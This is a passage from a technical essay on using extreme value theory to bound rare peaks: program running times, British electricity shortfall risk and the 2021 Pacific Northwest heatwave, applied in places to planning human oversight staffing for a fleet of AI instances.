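The method also extrapolates much further than the invented robotaxi operator, which looked ahead about nine times the length of its record. Going from 650 runs to a billion hours of runs is a factor of about 550 billion. Suppose that excesses over the level that one run in 650 exceeds have a scale of one microsecond. The bound is then 27 microseconds above that level if the shape is zero, 139 if it is 0.1 and 9 if it is −0.1. A few hundred runs could not distinguish these shapes, so the result depends on a good reason to fix the shape at zero.

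### Assumptions met by design

Supporters of the timing method propose changing the processor until it satisfies the statistical assumptions, which hydrologists cannot do with a river.

Many ordinary caches make room for new data by discarding whatever has gone unused for longest. With such a cache, a program that starts from the same state with the same inputs takes the same time on every run. Repeating the test a thousand times therefore gives no more information than running it once, and a slightly different starting state in the aircraft could make every run much slower. If the cache discards an entry at random instead, running times vary randomly, and a few hundred runs sample the same probabilities that will apply in flight. The engineers also reset the hardware before each run so that one run can't affect the next. For a given path through the program, the running times are then independent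 and have the same distribution because of how the machine is built, rather than because they passed a statistical test.

Other kinds of variation are easier to cap. Some processors take longer to divide certain numbers, so a test mode can make every division take its maximum time. Measured times are then at least as long as those in real use.

Cazorla, Vardanega and colleagues (2013) state this as a rule in *Upper-bounding Program Execution Time with Extreme Value Theory*. For each source of variation, the engineer must cap its effect, randomise it or ensure that it has exactly the same distribution in testing and in use. The researchers support the method but stress that extreme value theory does not show whether the measurements are representative. The measurements must represent every run in an aircraft's working life, which is about 6.3 billion runs for a program that runs ten times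 a second in an aircraft that flies 80% of the time for 25 years.

Davis and Cucu-Grosjean conclude that randomised hardware is neither necessary nor sufficient for applying extreme value theory to program running times. The theory also covers weakly dependent runs, and several groups have fitted tail models to times from ordinary processors, which industry prefers to custom ones. Randomising the cache is not enough because it does not affect other sources of variation. Lima and colleagues (2016) found that a random cache of the wrong size could make a fit harder or impossible.

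Supporters accept part of this criticism. Milutinovic, Mezzetti and colleagues, in *On uses of Extreme Value Theory fit for industrial-quality WCET analysis* (2017), reply that an expert has to identify every source of variation and deal with each one separately. They add that a failed fit is not a problem when a program's running time hardly varies and the tests are representative, because the longest observed time is then already a good estimate.

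Randomisation can also create rare bad cases. Some designs randomly choose where each block of memory may go in the cache. Reineke (2014) pointed out that a layout with a probability of one in a million might cause a large number of slow memory reads. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of missing that layout, even though it would occur about 360 million times as often as the aviation target allows. Supporters responded with methods that search for such layouts and work out how many runs a test needs to include them. In one case, the required number of runs rose from 3,000 to 500,000. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2019) judged that none of these methods could yet guarantee trustworthy results for realistic programs.

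### Paths that the tests leave out

Even on a perfectly randomised processor, a program can take many paths through its code. Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues state that their bound holds only for the paths that the tests covered. They checked this on an artificial program whose longest path they knew. The bounds were safe as long as the tests included that path, and how often it was run made little difference. If the tests missed that path, the measurements gave no basis for a bound.

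Testing every path through a complex program is infeasible because each loop and branch multiplies the number of paths. The untested paths may also be the slowest. Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues (2017) point out in *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time* that the longest paths deal with abnormal situations, such as a steering system's response to a burst tyre, which would be dangerous to reproduce in a real car. A log of normal driving would omit these paths, just as Boston's logs would omit a lockdown.

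Lima and colleagues showed that the fitted bound also depends on how often each input occurs in testing, so the bound can be too low if the mix of inputs is different in use.

Supporters answer that engineers should fit a separate model to each path and use the highest resulting bound, so they don't need to know how often each path occurs. Milutinovic and colleagues tried this on a railway signalling program with ten tested paths. When they pooled the times from two paths, the bound fell below both separate bounds, but when they pooled another two, it rose far above both. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean note that nobody compared these bounds with a much longer set of measurements, so it is unclear whether the low one was unsafe.

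Engineers can also test a padded copy of the program. Extra memory reads make every path in the copy at least as slow as any path in the original, so they can time whichever path is convenient. The padding raised the bound by up to 50% in benchmarks, and the method works only with one simple type of random cache.

### What tests of independence and fit can show

The 2012 study also tested its assumption that all runs had the same distribution. The researchers compared pairs of samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Every p-value was above 0.05, which means only that the data contain no strong evidence against the assumption. The researchers concluded that the runs were identically distributed, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

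This test was very unlikely to fail, because the researchers drew both samples at random from the same 10,000 runs. Two such samples will nearly always look alike, even if the machine slowed down steadily throughout the measurements. Comparing the first 5,000 runs with the last 5,000 would have been much more likely to detect a drift.

They tested for independence with a runs test, which marks each running time as above or below the average and checks whether the marks alternate about as often as they would by chance. This mostly measures dependence among ordinary times, so the slowest times could still cluster in data that pass. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean describe measurements from a graphics processor that would have passed the runs test despite a strong relationship between successive times. The extremes were independent in that case, so a tail model was still usable, but the runs test could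 not have shown this.

Guet and colleagues (2017) found that resampling a series of measurements can hide the dependence between them and lower the fitted bound, possibly to an unsafe level. Shuffling a fleet's log before testing it would likewise hide the long outages.

Dependence between runs also limits what an engineer can do with a correct bound. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean give the example of a program that cycles through four paths, which take about 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time. A randomly chosen run has a 25% chance of taking about 40, but a run that follows one of about 30 is certain to. Multiplying the chances for separate runs would therefore give the wrong chance of several late runs in a row, which is what matters in a system that can survive one late result but not ten.

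Supporters reply that their argument rests on the processor's design and that the tests only confirm it for a given sample. This is a good reply for a machine they designed to be random, but for a machine or fleet that nobody designed that way, the only evidence of independence is the tests, which are weak.

Comparing a bound with a much larger set of new measurements is more informative. Hansen and colleagues (2009) fitted Gumbel distributions to over 100 tasks on a commercial processor and then collected more data, including over two million further runs of one task. The models predicted extreme times much better than the longest observed time did, but for some tasks very long runs were more common than predicted. Two million runs are far too few to check probabilities as low as $10^{-15}$.

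### Whether an exponential tail is always safe

These programs always finish, so their running times have a ceiling and the true shape should be negative, although nobody knows where the ceiling is. Milutinovic and colleagues argue that it is safe to fix the shape at zero, which gives an exponential tail, because at low enough probabilities that tail lies above any tail with a ceiling. If the data suggest a positive shape, they attribute this to the sample and recommend collecting more runs or changing the block size.

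Their example is a signal-processing program that they timed 1,000 times. The 40 longest times gave a shape estimate of 0.086, about half a standard error from zero, and the 15 longest gave −0.55. At a probability of $10^{-15}$, an exponential tail fitted to the 40 longest times gave a bound of about 5.6 million clock cycles. Letting the shape vary and using the 95 longest times gave a bound of more than 23 million, even though a test did not reject an exponential tail for those 95 either. When the researchers extended the record to five million runs, the exponential curve stayed just above the observed times. This is encouraging, but the target probability is about 200 million times smaller than one in five million.

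Reghenzani, Massari and Fornaciari (2018), in *The Misconception of Exponential Tail Upper-Bounding in Probabilistic Real-Time*, object that it matters whether the engineer sets the shape to zero before or after fitting. If the engineer fits all the parameters and then changes a negative shape to zero, the new curve is higher everywhere. If the engineer sets the shape to zero first, the fitted scale is smaller, to match the same data, and part of the curve is too low. The next table compares two tails that both have an average excess of 100.

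| Excess over the threshold | Chance of more, shape −0.4 | Chance of more, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 37% |
| 179 | 17% | 17% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 350 | 0 | 3% |

The exponential tail is unsafe up to an excess of about 179 and safe beyond it. Reghenzani and colleagues say that this crossing point has no upper limit and that an engineer can't locate it without knowing the true shape. Under their assumption of equal averages, however, the crossing point is never more than twice the average excess. About one exceedance in seven would pass that level under the exponential fit. Their objection therefore matters for levels that a process passes fairly often, but it doesn't undermine a bound at $10^{-15}$.

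A positive shape is a bigger danger. Programs finish, so their running times have a ceiling, but it may be too far above the measured times to visibly affect them, just as fleet size may not visibly affect recorded loads. Lima and colleagues found negative, zero and positive shapes in different experiments, and some samples that no extreme value distribution fitted.

Fedotova and colleagues (2017) found that both an exponential and a power-law tail fitted 24 extreme times from a timer task on a small computer, but the two tails gave very different bounds. At a probability of one in ten million, the exponential bound was 2.5 milliseconds and the power-law bound was 11.3 milliseconds. At one in a billion, they were 7.7 and 5,900 milliseconds. With so few values, a test rarely rejects an exponential tail, so adjusting the sample until the test accepts one gives little protection. In 2019, Davis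 and Cucu-Grosjean found that researchers still disagreed about whether an exponential tail was enough.

Jiménez Gil and colleagues add that the probability given for a fitted bound usually differs from the chance of exceeding it in practice, because the tests are incomplete and the engineer must choose a block size and other settings. Even two implementations of the same fitting method can give different bounds.

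### Bounds from probability inequalities

Some researchers avoid fitting a tail altogether. Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds on average. At most one run in ten can take 100 milliseconds or more, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above 10. This is Markov's inequality, and it holds for any distribution of running times. More generally, if $f$ is positive and increasing,

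$$P(X \ge b) \le \frac{E[f(X)]}{f(b)},$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all runs. Taking $f(x) = x^k$ with a higher power $k$ often gives a tighter bound. If the standard deviation is 2 milliseconds, squares reduce the limit on runs of 100 milliseconds or more from 10% to about 1%. Cubes reduce it to about 0.1% if the distribution is symmetric. An existing method called MEMIK tries many powers and keeps the lowest bound, so the engineer has no threshold or block size to choose.

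High powers exaggerate the influence of a few very slow runs, which makes the bound too high when the tail is heavy. In *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025) tested a function that estimates acceleration in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. The MEMIK bound at a probability of one in 1,000 was about twice the longest observed time. They replaced the powers of $x$ with powers of the arctangent and the hyperbolic tangent, which level off as $x$ grows. In simulations with a million runs from each of several known distributions, the new bounds were often tighter, though for some distributions the arctangent made almost no difference. They also report that the new bounds were safe and tighter for heavy-tailed Autoware data.

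The inequality is a theorem about the true average of $f(X)$, but the engineer knows only the average in the sample. If the longest measured time is $M$, the average of $X^k$ in the sample is at most $M^k$, so for any longer time $b$ the estimated bound is at most

$$\left(\frac{M}{b}\right)^k.$$

This shrinks to zero as $k$ increases. With no limit on $k$, the method would imply that no future run can exceed the longest one on record. Toba and colleagues therefore limit $k$ with an existing safeguard, which raises the bounds at very low probabilities. The engineer no longer chooses a threshold, but the bound still depends on a rule for how far to trust the sample.

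### A self-driving system without extrapolated times

In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) studied another part of Autoware for the company TIER IV. The scan matcher works out where a vehicle is by aligning each laser scan with a map. A new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds. Among inputs chosen to stress the program, the fastest typically took 7.7 milliseconds to process and the slowest took up to 988.

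Takano first limited the amount of work the program could do. The new version accepts at most 2,000 points per scan, compares each with at most 64 nearby map cells and makes at most 31 passes. This allows at most $2{,}000 \times 64 \times 31 = 3{,}968{,}000$ comparisons, and Takano built an input that reaches this number. If a scan has too many points, the program returns an error. If a point has too many nearby cells, the program marks the result as unreliable and the vehicle's existing fallback takes over.

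Limiting comparisons does not limit running time, so Takano also timed the stress inputs and fitted a GPD to the slowest 5% of times in each session. The analysis had to pass checks for independence and for fit within the sample before any extrapolated value could be used, and it failed both. The correlation between nearby runs reached 0.74, compared with about 0.03 expected for independent runs, and one of the 18 fits did not match its data. One estimate from the pooled data looked plausible, at only 6.5% above the longest observed time, but Takano reported no extrapolated times. Takano published the fitted shapes only as diagnostics and relied on the enforced limits and the observed maxima.

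The result is less ambitious than a bound at $10^{-15}$ because it guarantees only a maximum amount of work. The time that work took was measured on one particular computer.

### What a fleet of AI instances could copy

An operator could fix some sources of variation at their upper limits during analysis. For example, it could replay a year of logged requests through a simulated queue in which every request takes the longest time the rules allow. The resulting loads would be at least as high as the real ones for the same requests, so the operator wouldn't have to model how handling times change in a crisis.

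The operator could also randomise the timing of events that it controls, such as agents' restarts. These events can still bunch together occasionally. As with the rare cache layouts, a short log might miss this, so the operator would have to calculate how often it happens.

Software agents are the closest match to programs on a test bench, because an operator can reset them to the same saved state before each replay. Robotaxi companies can do this only in simulation. The results from replaying a software agent apply until the model or its instructions change.

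Separate models for separate causes would also help, but the bounds would need to be combined differently. A program takes one path per run, so the highest of the separate bounds covers every run. A fleet can have a power failure during the evening rush, and the loads then add up. If the bound is 60 instances needing help at once for the rush and 300 for a power failure, the operator should plan for closer to 360.

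An analyst can easily copy Takano's checks by deciding, before looking at the results, which failed tests would rule out an extrapolation. If any of those tests failed, the analyst would publish only the observed maximum and the enforced limits.

The assumptions about the outside world are much harder to meet by design. A robotaxi company can't reset a city every hour, so traffic jams and unanswered requests carry over. It can't randomise substation fires, and an attacker who wants to overload the reviewers won't choose moments at random. It also has no list of every event that could stop its fleet, whereas a program's source code contains every path the program can take.

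Fleets also produce data far more slowly. A task that runs every 10 milliseconds produces 360,000 running times in an hour, while a fleet would need 41 years to record that many hourly peaks.

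## Peak electricity demand in Great Britain

A grid operator, like the operator of a robotaxi fleet, needs to estimate how often demand will exceed the capacity available to meet it. Neither can reset conditions and run them again, but the grid operator has many years of hourly records. Extreme value methods have done fairly well on this problem in Great Britain, where demand usually peaks in the early evening in very cold winter weather.

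### Expected hours of shortfall

A *capacity adequacy* study estimates the risk that a power system will have too little generation in a future season. Let $D$ be the demand in a randomly chosen hour of that season, $W$ the output of wind farms and $X$ the output available from conventional power stations. The surplus is

$$Z = X + W - D,$$

and the system is short whenever $Z$ is negative. For a season of $n$ hours, engineers summarise the risk with two averages:

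$$\text{LOLE} = n\,P(Z<0), \qquad \text{EEU} = n\,E[\max(-Z,\,0)].$$

The *loss of load expectation* (LOLE) is the expected number of hours of shortfall, and the *expected energy unserved* (EEU) is the expected amount of energy demanded but not supplied. A shortfall of 2 gigawatts (GW) that lasts three hours counts as three hours towards the LOLE and 6 gigawatt-hours towards the EEU.

The British government's standard is a loss of load expectation (LOLE) of three hours a year. According to *Winter Outlook 2026/27* (2026), by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, LOLE counts hours when demand exceeds supply after NESO has used its standard tools but before it takes emergency action. In most cases, the report adds, customers would notice nothing. The European Union's usual definition counts only hours when customers lose power, so three hours there means a much higher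 risk than three hours in Britain, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) points out.

### Demand minus wind as a single quantity

The weather that brings the highest demand may also bring little wind, and very few hours on record have both. Suppose demand is extreme in 1% of winter hours and the air is nearly still in 10%. The two coincide for about 3.5 hours per winter if they are independent, but for about 18 if the air is nearly still in half of the extreme-demand hours.

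Wilson and Zachary (2019), in *Using extreme value theory for the estimation of risk metrics*, subtracted wind output from demand in each past hour and fitted a GPD to the highest differences. They didn't need to model the dependence between demand and wind separately, because the hourly differences already reflect any tendency for cold and calm weather to coincide. They developed the method in response to concerns from National Grid, which ran the electricity system at the time, and it helped refine the risk estimates in the national capacity study.

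The data covered seven winters, from 2007–08 to 2013–14, each lasting 21 weeks from the last Sunday in October. The researchers left out older measurements because they didn't think those represented current demand. They multiplied each winter's demand by a factor that removed long-term trends, such as economic change, but kept the effect of the weather. For wind, they calculated what the turbines Britain had in January 2015, about 14 GW in total, would have produced at the wind speeds of each past hour. The resulting record shows the demand and wind output the 2014–15 system would have had in the weather of those seven winters.

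A separate model for the conventional power stations assumes that each station delivers either its full capacity or nothing, independently of the others. A hundred 500 MW stations that each work 90% of the time would supply 45 GW on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 GW. A shared cause of failure, such as a gas shortage, would widen that spread, as common shocks do in a fleet of AI instances. The model also assumes that failures are independent of demand minus wind generation, so if cold weather disabled power stations while raising demand, the true risk would be higher than the model's estimate.

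Wilson and Zachary compared the GPD with a *hindcast*, which uses the recorded differences as they are. For one winter it gives

$$\text{LOLE} = \sum_t P(X < d_t - w_t),$$

where $d_t$ and $w_t$ are the demand and wind output in hour $t$. An hour that passed without trouble still adds to the risk, because more stations might have been out of order at the time. But only a few hours add much, so a single observation can change the answer considerably. The hindcast also assumes that demand minus wind will never exceed its recorded maximum. The GPD uses less extreme hours to smooth out the few highest ones, and it allows for values beyond the record.

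### Seven winters of estimates

For the first winter, the estimated parameters drifted as the threshold rose to about 45 GW, roughly the 95th percentile, and showed no clear change above that. The same percentile suited the other winters, leaving about 176 hours above the threshold in each.

| Winter | Shape | LOLE from GPD (hours) | LOLE from hindcast | LOLE assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
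| 2007–08 | −0.32 | 2.82 | 3.07 | 2.74 |
| 2008–09 | −0.30 | 2.22 | 2.29 | 3.05 |
| 2009–10 | −0.22 | 4.02 | 3.85 | 5.45 |
| 2010–11 | −0.28 | 16.77 | 17.60 | 17.81 |
| 2011–12 | −0.24 | 1.92 | 1.95 | 1.56 |
| 2012–13 | −0.24 | 7.69 | 7.97 | 5.64 |
| 2013–14 | −0.38 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Mean | | 5.08 | 5.27 | 5.22 |

(These are not Britain's true risks, because the researchers added random errors to the power stations' capacities to protect confidential data.)

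The GPD and the hindcast give very similar estimates. The 95% interval for the mean runs from 1.92 to 9.37 hours with the GPD and from 1.97 to 9.79 hours with the hindcast, so fitting the tail narrows the interval by only about 5%. Moving the threshold to the 90th or 98th percentile changed the mean by about 0.1 hours. These results are good evidence that the GPD describes these seven winters well, but weaker evidence about future winters, because both methods used the same data and the study did not compare their estimates with later winters.

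Most of the uncertainty comes from having only seven winters of data. The winter of 2010–11 accounts for 47% of the total LOLE, and without it the mean would be 3.1 hours instead of 5.1. Hours within a winter depend on one another, so Wilson and Zachary calculated the interval by resampling whole winters. A resample of seven winters has a 34% chance of leaving out 2010–11. They add that the interval is arguably too narrow, because resampling can't produce a winter worse than the worst on record.

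Assuming independence between demand and wind hardly changed the mean, but only because errors in different winters offset each other. It raised the LOLE by more than a third for 2008–09 and 2009–10 and lowered it by more than a quarter for 2012–13. When the researchers pooled all seven winters before fitting, assuming independence gave an LOLE of 4.46 hours, compared with 5.26 for the GPD. They suggest that long-lasting weather patterns may link demand and wind across winters even when the link within a single winter is weak. The intervals overlap heavily, so seven winters are too few to establish how strong the dependence is, but an analyst who uses the differences directly doesn't need to know.

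### Why the grid is an easier case

Estimating an LOLE of a few hours requires little extrapolation. Demand minus wind would exceed its three-hours-a-winter level for about 21 hours over seven winters, so that level lies within the record, unlike the ten-year level for the invented robotaxi fleet.

The negative shape parameters also limit how much the extreme level rises over longer periods. With the parameters for 2010–11, demand minus wind exceeds 55.4 GW for one hour a winter and 56.6 GW, only 2% more, for one hour in ten such winters.

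The causes of high demand also recur every year. According to NESO, winter demand has historically peaked between the first week of December and the first week of February, and never at a weekend or in the Christmas fortnight. Seven winters include more than 200 weekday evenings in that period. By contrast, Waymo's logs from before December 2025 apparently contained no blackout comparable to the one in San Francisco.

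The record covers only seven winters, so it could still be missing a rare kind. If winters are interchangeable, there is a one in eight chance that the next one is worse than all seven, and a 59% chance that at least one of the next ten is.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's panel reports that NESO expects peak demand to grow by about 22% over the next decade, with large uncertainty about data centres. Multiplying an old winter's demand by a single factor assumes that demand grows by the same proportion in every hour. Heat pumps will probably add more demand on cold days than on mild ones, which would stretch the upper tail. Analysts can't simply wait for more data, because the oldest winters become less relevant as new ones arrive.

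### What the British operator uses now

For the winter of 2026–27, NESO has moved closer to Wilson and Zachary's treatment of dependence. Its new model samples past demand together with renewable output from the same hour. NESO does not mention a fitted tail in its description, so the method resembles the hindcast more than the GPD.

In June, the old model gave a margin of 5.5 GW, or 8.8% of peak demand in typical cold weather. NESO expected the new model to give about 10.0%. NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026), published with the full forecast in October, put the margin at 5.9 GW, or about 9.5%. NESO attributes the increase since June to its improved method rather than to a better outlook.

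In June, both models gave an LOLE below 0.1 hours, or less than one hour of shortfall in ten years on average. An LOLE this low depends on much rarer conditions than the five-hour LOLE in Wilson and Zachary's study. The close agreement between the GPD and the hindcast at five hours therefore does not guarantee that they would agree at this lower level.

NESO also simulates 30,000 winters to forecast the spare capacity on each day. The simulated weather is based on data since 1987, so the simulations contain only about 39 winters of evidence. The government's panel warns that the 34 weather years in NESO's modelling of imports may be too few to capture the largest risks. The panel is most concerned about winters with several *dunkelflauten*, long spells with little wind or sun. NESO's *Resource Adequacy in the 2030s* illustrates possible shortfalls in February 2031, 2036 and 2041 using the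 weather of 1986, which is a year too early to be included in the data for the winter simulations.

The panel also found it hard to see how NESO's demand forecasts treat extreme outcomes and correlations between different causes of uncertainty, and asked NESO to explain both. An outsider would need these explanations to judge whether the low LOLE is credible.

### Peak loads of customer groups

Companies that run local networks need to know the peak load of individual customers, including new ones with no record. For decades, many have used Velander's formula, which estimates a customer's peak from its yearly consumption $E$ as $\alpha E + \beta\sqrt{E}$. Shi and colleagues derived a version from extreme value theory that gives the whole distribution of the peak. The level that the yearly peak stays below with probability $\tau$ is

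$$q_\tau = \alpha E + \left[b + s\,\frac{(-\ln \tau)^{-\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right]\sqrt{E}.$$

As in the square-root staffing rule for call centres, the second term grows more slowly than the first, so larger customers have lower peaks relative to their consumption.

Shi and colleagues fitted the model to 15-minute meter readings from Dutch government offices, financial holding companies and industrial firms between 2022 and 2024. Each group had about 700 to 960 customers a year. With four parameters ($\alpha$, $b$, $s$ and $\xi$), the model predicted held-out customers' peaks about as well as an earlier model with 82. That comparison covered only values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.9, so it did not test the extreme tail.

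When Shi and colleagues fitted the full distribution, they estimated shapes between about 0.13 and 0.45, whereas Wilson and Zachary's were all negative. The two results are compatible because Shi and colleagues used one peak per customer, so their tail partly reflects differences between customers, while the national total adds up millions of customers whose peaks rarely coincide. An operator should therefore not apply a shape estimated from individual cities or teams to its whole fleet. Predicting a group's peak requires knowing the correlation between its members, which Shi and colleagues are still working on.

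A company with hundreds of teams using software agents could try a similar model to predict a new team's peak load from its expected number of requests. No robotaxi company operates in enough cities to do the same for a new city.

### Requests minus available staff

A fleet operator could use Wilson and Zachary's subtraction by recording every hour the oversight load minus the number of agents on duty. A storm that strands cars may also keep agents at home, and the difference captures both effects without a model of how they are related.

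Suppose that each agent helps one instance at a time and that the difference is above −10, meaning that fewer than ten agents are free, in 1% of hours. If the excesses above −10 have an exponential tail with a scale of 3, the chance of a shortage in any one hour is

$$0.01 \times e^{-10/3} \approx 0.00036,$$

or about three hours a year. During a shortage, three instances are waiting on average, so the equivalent of the EEU is about nine instance-hours of waiting a year.

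Because a backlog inflates the load, the record should come from a centre that usually keeps up, or from a simulation with enough staff.

When the operator changes its roster, it also needs to update the record. Wilson and Zachary applied old wind speeds to new turbines, and the operator could do something similar by saving each hour's requests and the share of scheduled staff who were available, then applying them to next year's roster. This would keep each hour's requests matched with that hour's absences, but it would not account for how new software would change the requests.

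The subtraction should count only staff who can help. In the last week of November 2026, NESO issued ten notices, including revisions, warning that spare capacity might be too low, and later cancelled them all. IBTimes UK's *Great Britain Gets Three Days of Electricity Margin Notices for First Time* (2026) reports that national margins were as high as 8 GW, but that limits on the transmission lines kept Scottish wind power from reaching the places that needed it. Watts notes in *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days* (2026) that every notice excluded more generation because of network limits than the shortfall it warned of. On one afternoon, NESO wanted another 2.79 GW while network limits excluded almost 6 GW. If a company's staff can each help in only one city or with one kind of software, it needs to do the subtraction separately for each group.

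## The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

The GPD fits to British electricity demand all had negative shapes, but Wilson and Zachary didn't have to rely on the ceilings these implied. Fits to yearly temperature maxima often have negative shapes too, which imply a ceiling on how hot a place can get. In June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada rose far above many of these ceilings.

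### Records broken by up to five degrees

The heat peaked between 27 and 29 June, about a month before the usual hottest time of year. On 29 June, the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C. This beat Canada's previous record by 4.6 °C (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024, *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*). *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) reports estimates of 619 excess deaths in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon. Pasche and colleagues give a total of more than 1,400.

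| Place | Record starts | Previous record | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland airport | 1938 | 41.7 °C | 46.7 °C |
| Seattle–Tacoma airport | 1948 | 39.4 °C | 42.2 °C |
| New Westminster, near Vancouver | 1875 | 37.6 °C | 41.4 °C |
| Average over the study area | 1950 | 34.0 °C | 39.7 °C |

The study area in the last row is a box containing Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. Philip and colleagues averaged each day's maximum temperature over the box and took the highest value of each year.

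Axios' *Last year's Northwest heat wave was one of globe's worst* (2022) reports a British study that compared heatwaves with each region's usual temperature variability. By that measure, only five other heatwaves worldwide since 1960 were more extreme.

### How the fit produced a ceiling

Philip and colleagues fitted a GEV to the 71 yearly maxima from 1950 to 2020, letting the location parameter rise in proportion to the global mean temperature and keeping the scale and shape constant. The model described those years very well. The area's hottest days had warmed about twice as fast as the globe.

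The fitted shape parameter $\xi$ was about −0.4. Because it was negative, the model had an upper limit, $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, which was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C (two standard errors) for the climate of 2021. The temperature that June was 4.2 °C above this limit and 2.9 °C above the top of its error range, so its probability under the fitted model was zero.

The study gives the shape and the ceiling but not the location or scale. A location of 32.0 °C and a scale of 1.4 °C, both invented here, would produce the same ceiling, since $32.0 + 1.4/0.4 = 35.5$. The next table keeps those two values and changes only the shape.

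| Shape | 100-year level | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 34.9 °C | 35.5 °C |
| −0.3 | 35.5 °C | 36.7 °C |
| −0.2 | 36.2 °C | 39.0 °C |
| −0.1 | 37.2 °C | 46.0 °C |
| 0 | 38.4 °C | none |

With 71 maxima, an error of 0.1 in the shape parameter would not be unusual. An error of that size moves the ceiling by about one degree when the shape is near −0.4, but by seven degrees between −0.2 and −0.1. The ceiling is therefore the least reliable estimate from the fit. The 100-year level is much steadier, because the record contains some information about temperatures that high.

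The published range of 1.3 °C was far too narrow, perhaps partly because of how the researchers calculated their uncertainties. They refitted the model to many random resamples of the recorded years. No resample can contain a year hotter than the hottest on record, so none can show how such a year would change the fit.

In *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, Bercos‐Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022) fitted a separate GEV to each American weather station, with a location parameter that depended on greenhouse gases. They too found that most of the heatwave's highest temperatures were above the fitted ceilings. Adjusting for the warming trend did not prevent temperatures from exceeding the ceilings, whether analysts used an area average or single stations.

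### Refitting after the record

Philip and colleagues tried two other ways to fit the model. The first left the 2021 temperature out of the data but rejected every set of parameters with a ceiling below that temperature. The shape parameter rose to about −0.2, and the curve fitted the earlier years noticeably worse. This fit still gave the heatwave a return period of at least 10,000 years.

The other way was to treat 2021 as an ordinary year and include it. This gave a scale of 1.70 °C, a shape of −0.20 and a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100. The new ceiling follows from these figures. It lies $1.70/0.20 = 8.5$ °C above the location, while the 1,000-year level lies

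$$\frac{1.70}{0.20}\left(1 - 0.001^{0.2}\right) \approx 6.4\ {}^\circ\text{C}$$

above it. The ceiling is therefore about 2.1 °C above the 1,000-year level of 39.7 °C, at nearly 42 °C. One additional value in a record of 71 had raised it by about 6 °C.

A GEV distribution gives no probability to values above its ceiling. Once the record included 39.7 °C, a maximum likelihood fit therefore had to raise the ceiling from 35.5 °C by at least 4.2 °C. Risser points out in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024) that a fitted ceiling is always higher than the largest measurement in the fit. Only later observations can therefore test the ceiling.

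The refitted model was not very informative either. The 95% interval for its shape parameter ran from −0.5, which implies a very low temperature ceiling, to 0, which implies no ceiling. Fits that included 2021 gave return periods of 700 years for Portland, 300 for Seattle and 1,000 for New Westminster, with lower limits of 70, 40 and 70 years. Philip and colleagues write that none of their three fits is fully satisfying, but they used the one that included 2021.

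Bercos‐Hickey and colleagues objected to including the 2021 data in the fits. They checked their station fits with a chi-squared test, which compares the number of observations in each temperature range with the number the model predicts. Without 2021, the p-values were generally above 0.2. With 2021, they fell below 0.05, because a curve adjusted to fit the 2021 temperatures no longer matched the other years. They took this as evidence that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution.

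The test supports that conclusion only weakly. A 1,000-year event in a 72-year record will tend to make the model fit poorly even if every year came from the same distribution. The good p-values before 2021 weren't strong evidence for the model either, since they showed only that 71 fairly ordinary summers were consistent with it.

Scientists studied the Pacific Northwest in 2021 because it had just been extraordinarily hot, which also creates a selection problem. If they include the event in the fit, they treat the year that prompted the study as if they had picked it at random, which can make extreme heat look too common. If they leave it out, they discard their most informative observation. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature* (Zeder, 2023) tested the usual method on climate simulations and artificial data. Fits to short records generally underestimated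 high return levels, and so made rare heatwaves seem rarer than they were. Selection added another bias that depended on whether the fit included the event.

### Borrowing strength from neighbouring stations

A single station's 71 summers give a noisy estimate of the shape parameter, but data from nearby stations could improve it because their climates are similar. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) fitted four models to data from 438 American stations for the summers of 1950 to 2020. They counted the stations where the 2021 temperature was above the fitted ceiling.

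| Model | Stations above their ceiling in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, with a greenhouse-gas trend | 38% |
| Each station alone, adding drought, El Niño and urban growth | 28% |
| As above, with parameters that vary smoothly between stations | 10.3% |
| As above, also allowing for stations that are hot together | 3.4% |

The largest improvement came from making the parameters vary smoothly with location and terrain, so that each station's estimate also uses data from neighbouring stations. The last model also accounts for the fact that one heatwave affects many stations, so their maxima in the same summer are not separate pieces of evidence. This is the spatial version of the clustering problem in the invented fleet's log. Without the variable for urban growth, 9.4% of stations would have been above the last model's ceilings. At every station, the 2021 temperature did not exceed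 the upper end of the 95% interval for the last model's ceiling.

These results show that much of the original failure came from estimating each station separately. But they don't show that anyone would have anticipated the heatwave. Zhang and colleagues kept 2021 out of the fits, but they designed the models after the heatwave, to explain it. The drought variable is also a June to August average calculated partly from temperature, so its 2021 value was not available before the heatwave and partly reflects it.

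Risser's later study looked beyond a single event, using data from 7,992 stations around the world. It withheld 1,545 temperatures that were extreme even among yearly maxima. Modern spatial methods could account for about 70% more of the supposedly impossible temperatures than the usual station-by-station method.

This is better evidence for pooling. However, counting how many withheld records fall below the ceiling favors models with high ceilings, and a model with no ceiling would get a perfect score, so an analyst also has to check that the model does not predict extreme heat too often.

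### A simulated climate with known odds

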